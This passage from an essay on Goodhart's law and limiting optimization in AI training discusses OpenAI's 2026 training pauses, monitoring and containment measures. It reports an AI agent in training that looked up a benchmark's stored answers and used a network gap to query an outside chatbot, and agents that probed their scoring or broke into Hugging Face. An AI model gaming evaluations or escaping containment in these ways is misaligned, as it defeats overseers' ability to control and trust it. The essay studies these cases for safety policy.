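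A more serious problem for developers is that they do the maximizing themselves. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring answer regardless of what the model values, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well. Turner's view could still be right about the trained system, which might not care about its score at all. But nobody knows how to train such values reliably or check that a model has them. Some agents in 2026 clearly did try to find out how they were scored, including many of those that broke into Hugging Face.

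### What OpenAI limited in 2026

OpenAI's training pauses are a useful test of how far a leading developer already follows a policy of limiting optimization. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The two main reasons it gave were the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks.

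During and after the pause, the company isolated its training systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. It also worked on reward models that better discouraged unsafe behaviour. Most of these measures limited what a model could access or how long it could misbehave unnoticed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, whatever proxy the company trains it on.

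On 20 September, an AI agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, without access to the live internet. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer in a stored copy of the benchmark's data. It also found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later.

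OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that it also abandoned the training run, even though the reward signal had correctly penalized the behaviour. This incident fits the claim in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training can miss an objective even when the objective is right. It is a poor example of a proxy breaking because of too much optimization. More training on that penalty might have reduced the behaviour, although the reward for finding the answer presumably encouraged it.

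OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced in October that training had resumed, with stronger containment and offline environments. The company had stopped because of incidents and dangerous capabilities, and it waited for better containment before restarting. It didn't cite a measured breaking point for either pause. Pausing could still make sense without one, since containment reduces the damage from faults that nobody has found yet. But containment doesn't show how much further the company can optimize its reward signals before results get worse.

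In August, OpenAI came closer to limiting optimization by keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further, saying developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier. To answer the critic's questions, that documentation would have to show how closely the proxy score has tracked independently checked performance so far, and state in advance what result would stop the run.
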